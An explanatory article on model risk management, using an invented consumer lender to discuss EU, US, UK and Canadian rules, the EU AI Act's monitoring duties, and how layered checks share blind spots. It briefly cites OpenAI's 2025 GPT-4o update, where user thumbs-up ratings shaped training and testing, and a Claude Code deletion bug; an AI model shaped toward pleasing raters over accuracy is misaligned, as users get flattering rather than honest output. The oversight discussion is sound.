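Say a bank's total exposure is €100 billion, and a mortgage model covers €20 billion of it. A change that cuts the mortgage figure to €18.4 billion lowers it by 8% and the bank's total by 1.6%, so the bank needs approval. Two equal steps would each cut the mortgage figure by about 4% and the total by about 0.8%, which is below every limit. The standards therefore forbid splitting a material change into smaller ones, with an exception for some changes phased in over more than a year. If the bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must use the higher one.

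The numerical limits for changes to a model apply only to decreases in exposure, because they are meant to prevent banks from holding too little capital. A change that made a bank refuse more good customers could stay within all of them.

The new standards classify fewer changes as material than the old ones did. The EBA says the number of approvals had strained supervisors and caused "undue delays" to model improvements. It decided against relying on numerical limits alone, which would have cut the number of changes classed as material by about 70%. It has submitted the standards to the European Commission and lists them as not yet applicable.

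The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has already changed its approval process. According to ECB (2026), it carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and banks' requests for first approvals or material changes triggered more than 90% of them. That left little time to check unchanged models that might have become less accurate. Since October 1, 2026, a bank can usually introduce a material change soon after it submits a complete application, if its internal reviewers confirm that the new model meets the rules.

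Until the ECB has investigated a changed model, risk weights can't fall below 98% of their previous level. If a bank's average weight is 30% and its new model gives 27%, the bank can start using the model at once but must apply a weight of 29.4%, so it gets only a fifth of the capital benefit. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still require an investigation before the bank uses the model.

### How long should a useful fix wait?

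The main reason to require approval before release is that some harms are hard to reverse. An independent reviewer may also find a fault that the developers missed, or ask an awkward question about who will bear the risk. But the old model stays in use during the review, with its known faults. Reviewers also miss things, as they did with Claude Code's deletion bug.

The lender can estimate when waiting is worthwhile. With its pension fix, it would approve about 30 more applicants a day, so a two-week review means about 420 more refusals. After a full release, a coding error that made one decision in ten wrong and took three days to notice would cause 3,000 wrong decisions. If every wrong decision is equally bad, the review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 14% chance of preventing such an error ($420/3{,}000$). With a 1% canary, the same error would cause only about 30 wrong decisions,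 so a two-week review would do more harm than good even if it were certain to find the error.

A canary is much less likely to catch harm that appears slowly. If some applicants enter pensions they don't have, the lender may approve loans they can't repay, and a two-week canary will end before any of those loans default. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on questions such as whether the lender checks pension income, and leave most coding errors to automated tests and the canary.

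The lender could also use the ECB's idea of releasing a change early but limiting its effect. It could start counting pensions after a short technical check, and cap the loans that depend on them at $10,000 until the validators finish.

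## How do these controls fit into model risk management?

Change control deals with one change at a time. A company uses model risk management to keep track of all its models, from design to retirement, and to decide how closely to check each one.

American banks built model risk management around SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 crisis, when banks relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn, and too few independent people questioned them. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the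 Federal Reserve's 12-page *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Which tools count as models, and how much they matter

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The lender's model 13 clearly qualifies, but the fixed rules that take over when it is off probably don't, even though the lender might use them to decide 10,000 applications on a bad day.

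Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It is higher when the model is complex, relies on many important assumptions, or uses poor or limited data. Materiality is how much the model matters to the bank, based on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements are generally more material.

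If the lender's average loan is $10,000, its 3,000 loans a day add up to about $11 billion a year. Model 13 therefore has high exposure, and it also manages credit risk, so the lender should check it thoroughly. A model that forecasts help desk calls may be just as complex, but a bad forecast only makes callers wait longer. The lender could list this model, watch its performance, and note what would make it material, such as a plan to use it to decide how many staff review loans.

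An accurate model can still be risky if people misuse it, as when staff used the score built for $10,000 loans to approve loans of $50,000. The agencies also advise banks to assess their models together. If the lender's approval, pricing and fraud models all use scores from one credit bureau, a fault at the bureau affects all three at once, and reviewers who assess each model separately could easily miss this shared dependence.

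### Effective challenge and validation

Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can get it changed. They need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing for others to act on it. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but they lacked the standing to stop the company from releasing it.

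Validation applies this scrutiny to a particular model, normally before its first use. It has three components under the guidance:

- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. A validator might ask why model 13 ignores income that applicants list as "other".
- *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring* tests whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

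Suppose model 13 predicted an average default rate of 4.0% for 3,000 loans that are now a year old, and 4.8% of them defaulted. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{3{,}000}} \approx 0.36 \text{ points}$$

so the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations. The validator would suspect that the predictions are too low and would look at more loans. If riskier borrowers still default more often than safer ones, the lender may only need to recalibrate the model, which means rescaling its probabilities. If the ranking has failed too, the developers probably have to build a new one.

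The agencies accept that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and choose suitable controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The lender's plan to count pensions early but cap the affected loans at $10,000 is an example.

### Inventories and bought-in models

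A model inventory lists a bank's models with enough information to understand their risks. The lender would record model 13's owner, purpose, inputs, known limitations, last validation, tripwires and fallback. It should also record which other programs use the scores. If the lender had kept such a list in spring 2022, it could have found within minutes every model that used Equifax's faulty scores.

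The same principles apply to models, data and parameter values that a bank buys. Suppliers often keep their code secret, so the bank has to learn what it can about the design, the development data and past performance, and then monitor the results itself. Outcomes analysis is especially useful because it doesn't require access to the code. A lender can group past borrowers by their bureau score and compare default rates without knowing how the bureau calculated the score. This comparison wouldn't have exposed Equifax's error quickly, though, because defaults take at least 120 days to appear.

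### What changed from 2011

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only complex methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | Each model at least once a year | As often as the model's use, methods and changes warrant |
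| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigor matters more than the organisational structure |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |

SR 26-2's narrower definition of model risk matters for lending. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant's loss seems to count as model risk only if the bank also loses money, through lost interest or a fine.

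A lender that relies on rollback should keep retired models in its inventory, following the 2011 approach. Model 12 is no longer in use, but the lender may need to restore it at short notice, so someone should check beforehand that it still suits current applicants.

The OCC had already begun to relax the annual cycle. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to a 2025 bulletin clarifying that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

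SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Banks therefore had good reason to treat it as more than advice.

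The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If borrowers repay the invented lender's loans evenly over three years, it has about $16 billion outstanding at any time, well below that threshold. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models, and this lender uses one model for every application. If the lender isn't a bank, it may fall outside these agencies' supervision and would be following the guidance by choice.

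### Where each control belongs

The agencies don't mention canaries or tripwires by name, but most runtime controls have a clear place in the process.

| Control | Place in model risk management | What a validator would ask the lender for |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks and lineage | Development, monitoring and documentation | Failed checks, and the decisions each fault affected |
| Tripwires | Ongoing monitoring | The reason for each limit, and a record of breaches |
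| Comparison of predictions with defaults | Outcomes analysis | Predicted and actual rates for loans of the same age |
| Fairness monitoring | Mainly compliance with credit-discrimination rules | Approval rates by group, with intervals |
| Feature attribution | Conceptual soundness | Evidence that the model uses its inputs sensibly |
| Shadow run | Testing and benchmarking | The cases on which the two models disagree most |
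| Canary release | Limited use with closer monitoring | Results for both models on the same days |
| Throttling | Limits on use | Who may lift the limit, and on what evidence |
| Retraining and rollback | Response to worsening performance | Evidence that the replacement suits current applicants |
| Fallback | Continuity of operations | A recent test under full load |
| Change control | Governance | The record and approval for each change |

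Fairness monitoring fits least well, because SR 26-2 doesn't discuss unequal treatment. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. A lender that based its monitoring on SR 26-2 alone could omit approval rates by group from its reports.

### From an alert to a committee decision

On Monday, September 14, first payments are due from 3,000 borrowers, and 87 fail to pay. That is 2.9%, just above the lender's limit of 2.8%, so the software alerts the credit analyst on duty. The analyst follows the response set in advance by checking the data feeds and, in the meantime, sending new applications for more than $20,000 to staff.

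The feeds look normal, and the lineage record shows no change to model 13 or its features. The analyst then splits the payments by where borrowers applied. Of the 600 borrowers who applied through one partner website, 39 (6.5%) missed the payment, compared with 48 (2.0%) of the other 2,400. At the 2.0% rate, about 12 of the partner's borrowers would have missed it, and a count as high as 39 would almost never occur by chance.

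On Tuesday the manager who owns model 13 calls the partner and learns that in mid-August the website began advertising to people whom other lenders had just refused. Model 13 has no input for recent refusals, so it predicts the same risk for these applicants as for anyone else with similar finances. The manager records this limitation in the inventory and proposes an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. Because missed payments have roughly tripled, the overlay would triple the predicted risk of everyone who applies through that website.

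A validator who did not work on model 13 reviews the proposal over the next two days. Model 12 gives the same borrowers almost the same predictions, so rollback wouldn't help. The validator also objects that the overlay is too large. In the lender's past data, groups that missed three times as many first payments later defaulted only about twice as often. Tripling the predictions would cause the lender to refuse many people who would have repaid.

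The model risk committee meets on Friday. The head of sales wants to wait a month for more data, since the website brings in a fifth of all loans. But the lender has made about 20,000 loans through the website since mid-August, and another month would add 18,000. Sending all 2,000 daily website applications to staff would take about 42 people, at ten minutes per application.

The committee instead doubles the predicted risk, so the lender will now refuse anyone from the website whom the model rates above 6%. It caps the remaining loans from the website at $5,000 and lifts the restriction on large loans from other sources. It also asks the compliance team to check how the overlay changes approval rates for older applicants. The first defaults from the mid-August loans can appear on December 13, so the committee will meet again that week to decide whether to keep the overlay or retrain the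 model with an input for recent refusals.

SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe a committee, and a smaller company might leave the decision to one senior manager. The important points are that the analyst could restrict the model within hours, without waiting for Friday, and that the validator had enough standing to change the manager's proposal.

### Why the US agencies left out generative AI

This process would not cover the lender's letter-writing assistant, because a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management. SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, such as model 13.

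OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" and base examinations on risk. Banks had asked for a similar change. CBA (2025), the trade group for consumer banks, told the White House science office that clearer guidance would remove barriers to AI, though it still considered the 2011 text an effective foundation. The American Banker piece agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that regulators have also signaled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks must still address its risks.

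Separate treatment also makes sense for a technical reason, because outcomes analysis compares a model's output with a later outcome, and a refusal letter has no later outcome to compare.

Critics object to removing the old framework without replacing it. American Banker argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their AI, and that the guidance doesn't help them answer. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had a named owner and validator. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies.

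The exclusion seems broader than the reasons for it justify. Outcomes analysis fits the assistant badly, but the lender could easily list the assistant in an inventory, name an owner, have an independent person challenge its design, and monitor samples of its letters. These steps would still apply when the supplier releases a better model.

### What regulators have done since April

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so yet. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, their questions covered Chinese models and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount,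 Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The same month, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The proposed guidance could matter a great deal to banks that rent their language models.

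The OCC took the most direct step on November 4, when it issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

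By this standard, the lender's assistant should face stricter controls when it sends letters than when it drafts them for staff. The example also shows an odd gap in SR 26-2. The agencies excluded fixed rules from the definition of a model, regardless of how much harm those rules could cause.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the controls that examiners may look for. Several match the runtime controls in use elsewhere:

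- A bank may document what an agent can do, which data it can reach, and when staff should review or suspend it.
- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
- For more consequential uses, the bank may test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure, including its fallback.

The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Staff could hardly approve all 3,000 letters a day, so the lender might require approval only for unusual cases and watch the rest. Watching is a control only if the person watching has the time and means to stop a bad letter.

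The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not ask them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most banks will probably still read it closely to see what an examiner might ask.

Examiners' power to act on a bad answer is less clear. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted a uniform definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" in a rule meant to focus attention on material financial risks (OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026)). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An assistant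 that gives applicants wrong reasons may do little damage to a bank's finances, so examiners may have to rely on consumer law to correct it.

### The UK and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's five principles cover how banks identify and classify models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which answers the American critics' question about who is accountable.

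SS1/23 also defines models more broadly than SR 26-2. Its definition allows qualitative outputs, so it could include a language model that writes letters. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying parts of the framework to complex rules that materially affect decisions, even if those rules don't count as models. The lender's fixed fallback rules might therefore get some scrutiny under SS1/23 but none under SR 26-2.

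Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and it covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions. As in the US, an institution matches the depth of its checks to the risk of each model.

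An international bank would do best to keep one inventory that meets the broadest definition of a model and mark which entries are relevant to each regulator. Separate inventories would make shared dependencies harder to find. However, under the broadest definition, validators who review hundreds of simple rules have less time for the models that matter most.

### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

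Unlike SR 26-2, the EU AI Act imposes legal duties. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. If the lender used model 13 to make loans in Germany, it would be both the provider, because it developed the system, and the deployer, because it would be using the system.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer | Applies to credit scoring from |
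|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign trained people with the authority to do so | December 2, 2027 |
| Monitoring in use (Articles 26 and 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and authorities if it presents a risk | December 2, 2027, in practice |
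| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report to the national authority, normally within 15 days | Inform the provider immediately, then the authority | December 2, 2027, in practice |

Six months of logs would not be enough for the lender, which waits about a year before it labels a loan as good. If it deleted them then, it couldn't compare most predictions with their outcomes or investigate a late complaint. Financial institutions have to keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them for longer than six months.

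Besides a stop button, the human-oversight duty requires that people be able to interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Staff who quickly confirm one loan after another would meet neither condition.

Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If model 13 discriminated against applicants because of their ethnicity, the lender would probably have to report it. Random errors in scores might not qualify, however many people they affected. The 15 days start when the company becomes aware of the incident, but it must report sooner if it links the incident to the system before then. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption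 of critical infrastructure.

After an incident, the provider has to investigate without altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The lender can still roll back to model 12 at once, but it should preserve model 13, its feature code and its logs exactly as they were. Knight Capital's technicians changed the code on live servers while looking for the fault, which increased the losses and would also have made a later investigation harder.

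The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to credit scoring on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, delayed them by 16 months. The official reason, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that the technical standards and the bodies that assess systems were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since completed a standard on quality management and are still working on the rest. The rules will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

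The table includes the words "in practice" because the law is awkwardly drafted. *Article 113* as amended delays the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2, 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the definition of a high-risk system does not yet apply to credit scoring, so they seem to have little effect on lenders before December 2027.

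The delay leaves applicants without these protections for 16 more months. But a duty to monitor is hard to enforce before anyone has agreed on what adequate monitoring involves. A lender can use the time to run its monitoring plan on model 13 and find out which alarms its staff can handle.

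## How well do the controls work together?

A lender that used every control described so far would have data checks, tripwires, canaries, restrictions and reviewers around a single model. The usual argument for layering them is that each catches some of what the others miss. Together they catch less if they tend to miss the same faults.

### When several checks miss the same fault

Suppose the lender has three checks, and each misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of faults.

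Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three checks, though each still misses 20% overall. If $m$ is each check's miss rate, $c$ the share of faults that no check can see, and $k$ the number of checks, the joint miss rate is

$$J = c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^k$$

With these figures $J$ is about 5.4%, so 54 faults in 1,000 get through instead of 8. This is still far fewer than the 200 that a single check would miss. But 50 of the 54 come from the shared blind spot, so adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth would lower the rate only to 5.1%. A much weaker check that worked differently, and caught half the faults in the blind spot and half of the rest, would lower it to 2.7%.

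The lender can't easily measure the blind spot from its own records. A standard way to estimate a total from two incomplete counts is to multiply them and divide by the overlap. Say 100 faults occurred, two checks caught 80 each, and 67 of those were the same faults. The estimate is $80 \times 80/67$, or about 95 faults. Together the checks caught 93, so the lender would conclude that it had missed two or three. It actually missed seven, and the estimate is too low because it leaves out the five faults that neither check could detect.

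Blind spots usually come from something the checks have in common:

| In common | How one problem defeats several checks | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The payment system records slow bank transfers as missed payments, which distorts the tripwire, the canary comparison and calibration by group | Compare a sample with bank records |
| Logs | Applications that time out never reach the log, so data checks and approval ratios both omit them | Compare the log with the web server's own count |
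| Baseline | The model ignored pensions last year too, so this year's figures look normal | Read a sample of refused applications |
| Team | The developers who overlooked a risk also wrote the tests and set the limits | Ask an outside validator to look for faults |

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o in 2025, when users' thumbs-up ratings shaped both the training and the A/B test.

Buying more monitoring tools may not help, because many of them monitor the same things. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the model and its outputs. Only eight of the 94 sources in their review cover four of the five system layers, and only two directly monitor changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

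### How one control can weaken another

Throttling can leave a canary with too little data. Suppose model 13 is scoring 100 applicants a day in a canary, and the lender, worried about losses, starts sending all applications above $10,000 to staff. If half of the applications are that large, the canary now scores only 50 applicants a day. After two weeks without harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as 0.43%, compared with 0.21% for the full canary, and the lender has learned nothing about large loans. It can recover part of the comparison by having model 13 score the large applications in a shadow run while staff decide them.

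Repairs can also hide a fault from later checks. If the lender's software replaces missing incomes with the median, a later check won't detect that any were missing. Similarly, if staff phone borrowers whom the model rates as risky and arrange easier payments, fewer of them default, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

Every deliberate fix also changes what counts as normal. Once the lender counts pensions as income, it approves more retired people, and a drift check that compares approvals with last year's will raise an alarm. If the lender resets the baseline at once, it may accept a new fault as normal. Keeping the old baseline alongside the new one for a month would be safer, though staff would have to read both. Naveed and colleagues list monitoring during such interventions as an open problem.

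Retraining can undo a fairness correction. Suppose a lender stops using applicants' device type as a model input because it lowered approvals for older people, and the approval ratio for applicants aged 62 or over rises from 0.78 to 0.86. Three months later, an automatic retrain that selects inputs for accuracy adds the applicant's email provider, which carries much of the same information, and the ratio falls to 0.79. This model could well pass a promotion test that counts only correct predictions, like the one in the retrain-alert-rollback framework. The lender therefore needs a fairness limit in its release criteria as well as in its monitoring.

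Privacy protections can block investigators from evidence they need, as they did when Anthropic was looking for its bugs in 2025. If the lender deletes surnames and addresses from old applications, it can no longer use them to estimate applicants' race. It could calculate the probabilities of each applicant's race first and keep only those, but it could not recalculate them later with a better method. Ten sources in the review report privacy problems in monitoring, and six offer some help with them.

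Finally, one fault can set off several alarms. An error at a credit bureau might trigger the drift check, the attribution check and the approval-rate tripwire on the same morning. Staff who receive three separate alerts may investigate the same fault three times, or start to ignore them. Suppose each of three independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal day and misses 20% of faults:

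| Rule | Normal days with a false alarm | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any check raises an alarm | 3% | 0.8% |
| Act if at least two do | 0.03% | 10.4% |

The lender can use both rules by having an analyst look into any single alarm and restricting the model automatically only when two checks agree.

### Missing outcomes for declined applicants

The lender gets no outcomes for the 7,000 applicants it declines each day, so the model's decisions determine which of its errors become visible. Suppose the model rates some self-employed applicants at 7% when their true risk is 12%. The lender approves them, more of them default than expected, and someone eventually notices. If the model rates them at 13% when their true risk is 8%, the lender refuses them all, and its default figures will never show that 92 of every 100 would have repaid.

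Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the new training data contain few or no loans to these people. Comparing the model with model 12 doesn't help either if model 12 was trained on the same approvals. Labelled accuracy, calibration and the canary's default rate all have the same gap in their data, so all three can miss the same fault.

The most direct remedy is to lend to a small random sample of people the model would refuse. Say 700 applicants a day have a predicted risk between 12% and 15%, and the lender picks ten of them at random and offers each $1,000. To estimate the default rate among everyone it could have lent to, it weights each loan by the inverse of the applicant's chance of getting one:

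$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in A}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of people who received loans, $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of receiving a loan, and $N$ is the total number of applicants in the approved group and the sampled band. An ordinary approval has a weight of 1, while each sampled loan represents 70 people.

After a year, the lender would have made 3,650 of these loans. If a tenth went to self-employed people and 8% of those defaulted, the standard error of that default rate would be about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to show that a prediction of 13% was too high. If 13% of all the sampled borrowers defaulted and the lender recovered nothing, it would lose about $475,000, less the interest from the other borrowers.

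One good objection to this is that some of these borrowers will be unable to repay, and a default harms them as well as the lender. That is a reason to keep the loans small and stay close to the cut-off. But people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $10,000, so the results could make the refused applicants look safer than they are. The sample also provides no evidence about applicants whom the model rates at 30%.

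A cheaper option is to check credit files later to see whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere. But this covers only applicants whom another lender accepted, who were probably the safer ones.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

Of the 94 sources in the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The figures look very different for academic publications and for "gray" literature, which here means mostly product websites and preprints:

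| Type of source | Presenting an approach or tool | No formal evaluation | Offline or controlled test | Live production test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 24 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Gray | 54 | 42 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 78 | 45 | 24 | 9 |

The 45 sources without a formal evaluation are mainly product websites, where companies have little reason to publish careful tests. Buyers therefore often have only the seller's claims to rely on, although the missing evaluations don't mean that the tools fail. The monitoring company Sentry, for example, reports that its product speeds up incident resolution by 20–30%, but the review found no formal evaluation behind such claims. The problem is worst for generative AI, where 46 of 50 sources are gray literature.

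The review excluded methods with only benchmark results and no evidence of real use, so it does not cover all research on monitoring. Most of the evaluations it found measured technical results such as detection accuracy and speed, and few examined whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results. No source covers all five layers, so none of the nine live tests can have covered a complete system.

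### What practitioners and hospitals report

Surveys show how common monitoring is, but not how well it works. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They recruited 63 through LinkedIn and X, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, which pays research participants. More than a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer.

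In this group, 77% monitored their live systems and 70% had run into problems after release, most often with the quality of the model's outputs. Only 47% used mainly automated monitoring. About 40% of respondents took three days or more to find and fix a problem.

About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, and teams may also start monitoring after something goes wrong.

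The 77% may be too high for the whole industry, since people who care about monitoring are more likely to answer a survey about it. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most live models had no monitoring. Both results could be right, because someone who monitors one model out of five would still answer yes when asked whether they monitor.

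American hospitals provide a larger and more representative sample. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of hospitals that had a 51% response rate in 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic health records, for example to estimate a patient's risk of readmission. These are the figures for hospitals that used such models:

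| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals said they did no checks. Nearly all of the rest didn't know, which is worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology.

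The table does not show how many hospitals check for bias after deployment. The survey asked separately about accuracy, bias and monitoring after deployment (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). A hospital that tested a model for bias once, before using it, could therefore count as having checked. The questions did specify data from the respondent's own hospital or health system, which matters for the independence of the checks because 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their record system. If a hospital also relied on that company's test results, a mistake by the supplier could affect both the model and the check.

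*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that a 2025 round of the survey found generative AI in 77% of hospitals, more than double the share the year before. The paper covers adoption but not evaluation, so the 2024 figures above remain the latest on checks. Better data may come from the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, which said in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework.

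### What monitoring costs

Staff time is probably the lender's largest cost. Checking 100 letters a day at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. Only about a third of respondents to the practitioner survey described their difficulties with monitoring, but those who did most often mentioned the extra work and expense of learning and adapting tools, handling false alarms, labelling, and storing large volumes of data.

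A shadow run of the loan model adds little to computing costs, because scoring 10,000 applications takes few resources, but a shadow run of the letter-writing assistant roughly doubles the cost of generating letters. A check that must finish before a letter goes out delays the letter, so the lender might check refusals immediately and check a sample of the rest overnight.

The lender can use the joint miss rate to decide whether another check is worth its cost. Suppose it has 20 serious faults a year, each missed fault costs $200,000, and each new check takes an analyst four hours a week at $70 an hour, or about $14,600 a year. With three checks and the 5% blind spot, a fourth check of the same kind would save about $12,600 a year, less than it costs. The weaker but different check would save about $107,000 a year.

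### What would a convincing test look like?

Testing each control separately would miss both the shared blind spots and the interference. Naveed and colleagues recommend planting faults throughout a system, including several at once, and measuring everything from the first alarm to the recovery. For the lender, a test along these lines could work as follows:

1. Replay a year of applications through a copy of the whole system. Outcomes arrive as late as they did in reality, and declined applicants have none.
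2. Have people who did not build the controls plant faults at random times. The staff who respond should not know when, and some weeks should contain no fault.
3. Record how many faults every control missed, how many wrong decisions each fault caused before someone contained it, whether staff found the true cause, and how many hours they spent.
4. Repeat the test with each control switched off in turn, and then with pairs switched off. If results improve without a control, it is interfering with something.

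About 100 planted faults would usually be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 0.8% from one of 5.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the lender would need to plant about 300 faults and miss none.

The planted faults have to include some that the lender's staff would not think of, or the test will miss the same faults that the controls miss. The lender could copy faults from other companies' incidents, such as Equifax's fixed date, Cloudflare's duplicated features and Anthropic's routing error.

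The strongest evidence would come from live use, because a replay can't show how customers, brokers or tired staff would react. A large company with 40 similar models could first give the full set of controls to 20 chosen at random, and compare them with the other 20 for a year. Independent reviewers should check a random sample of decisions from both groups, without knowing which controls each model had. The company should not compare the number of reported incidents, because better monitoring would probably lead to more reports.
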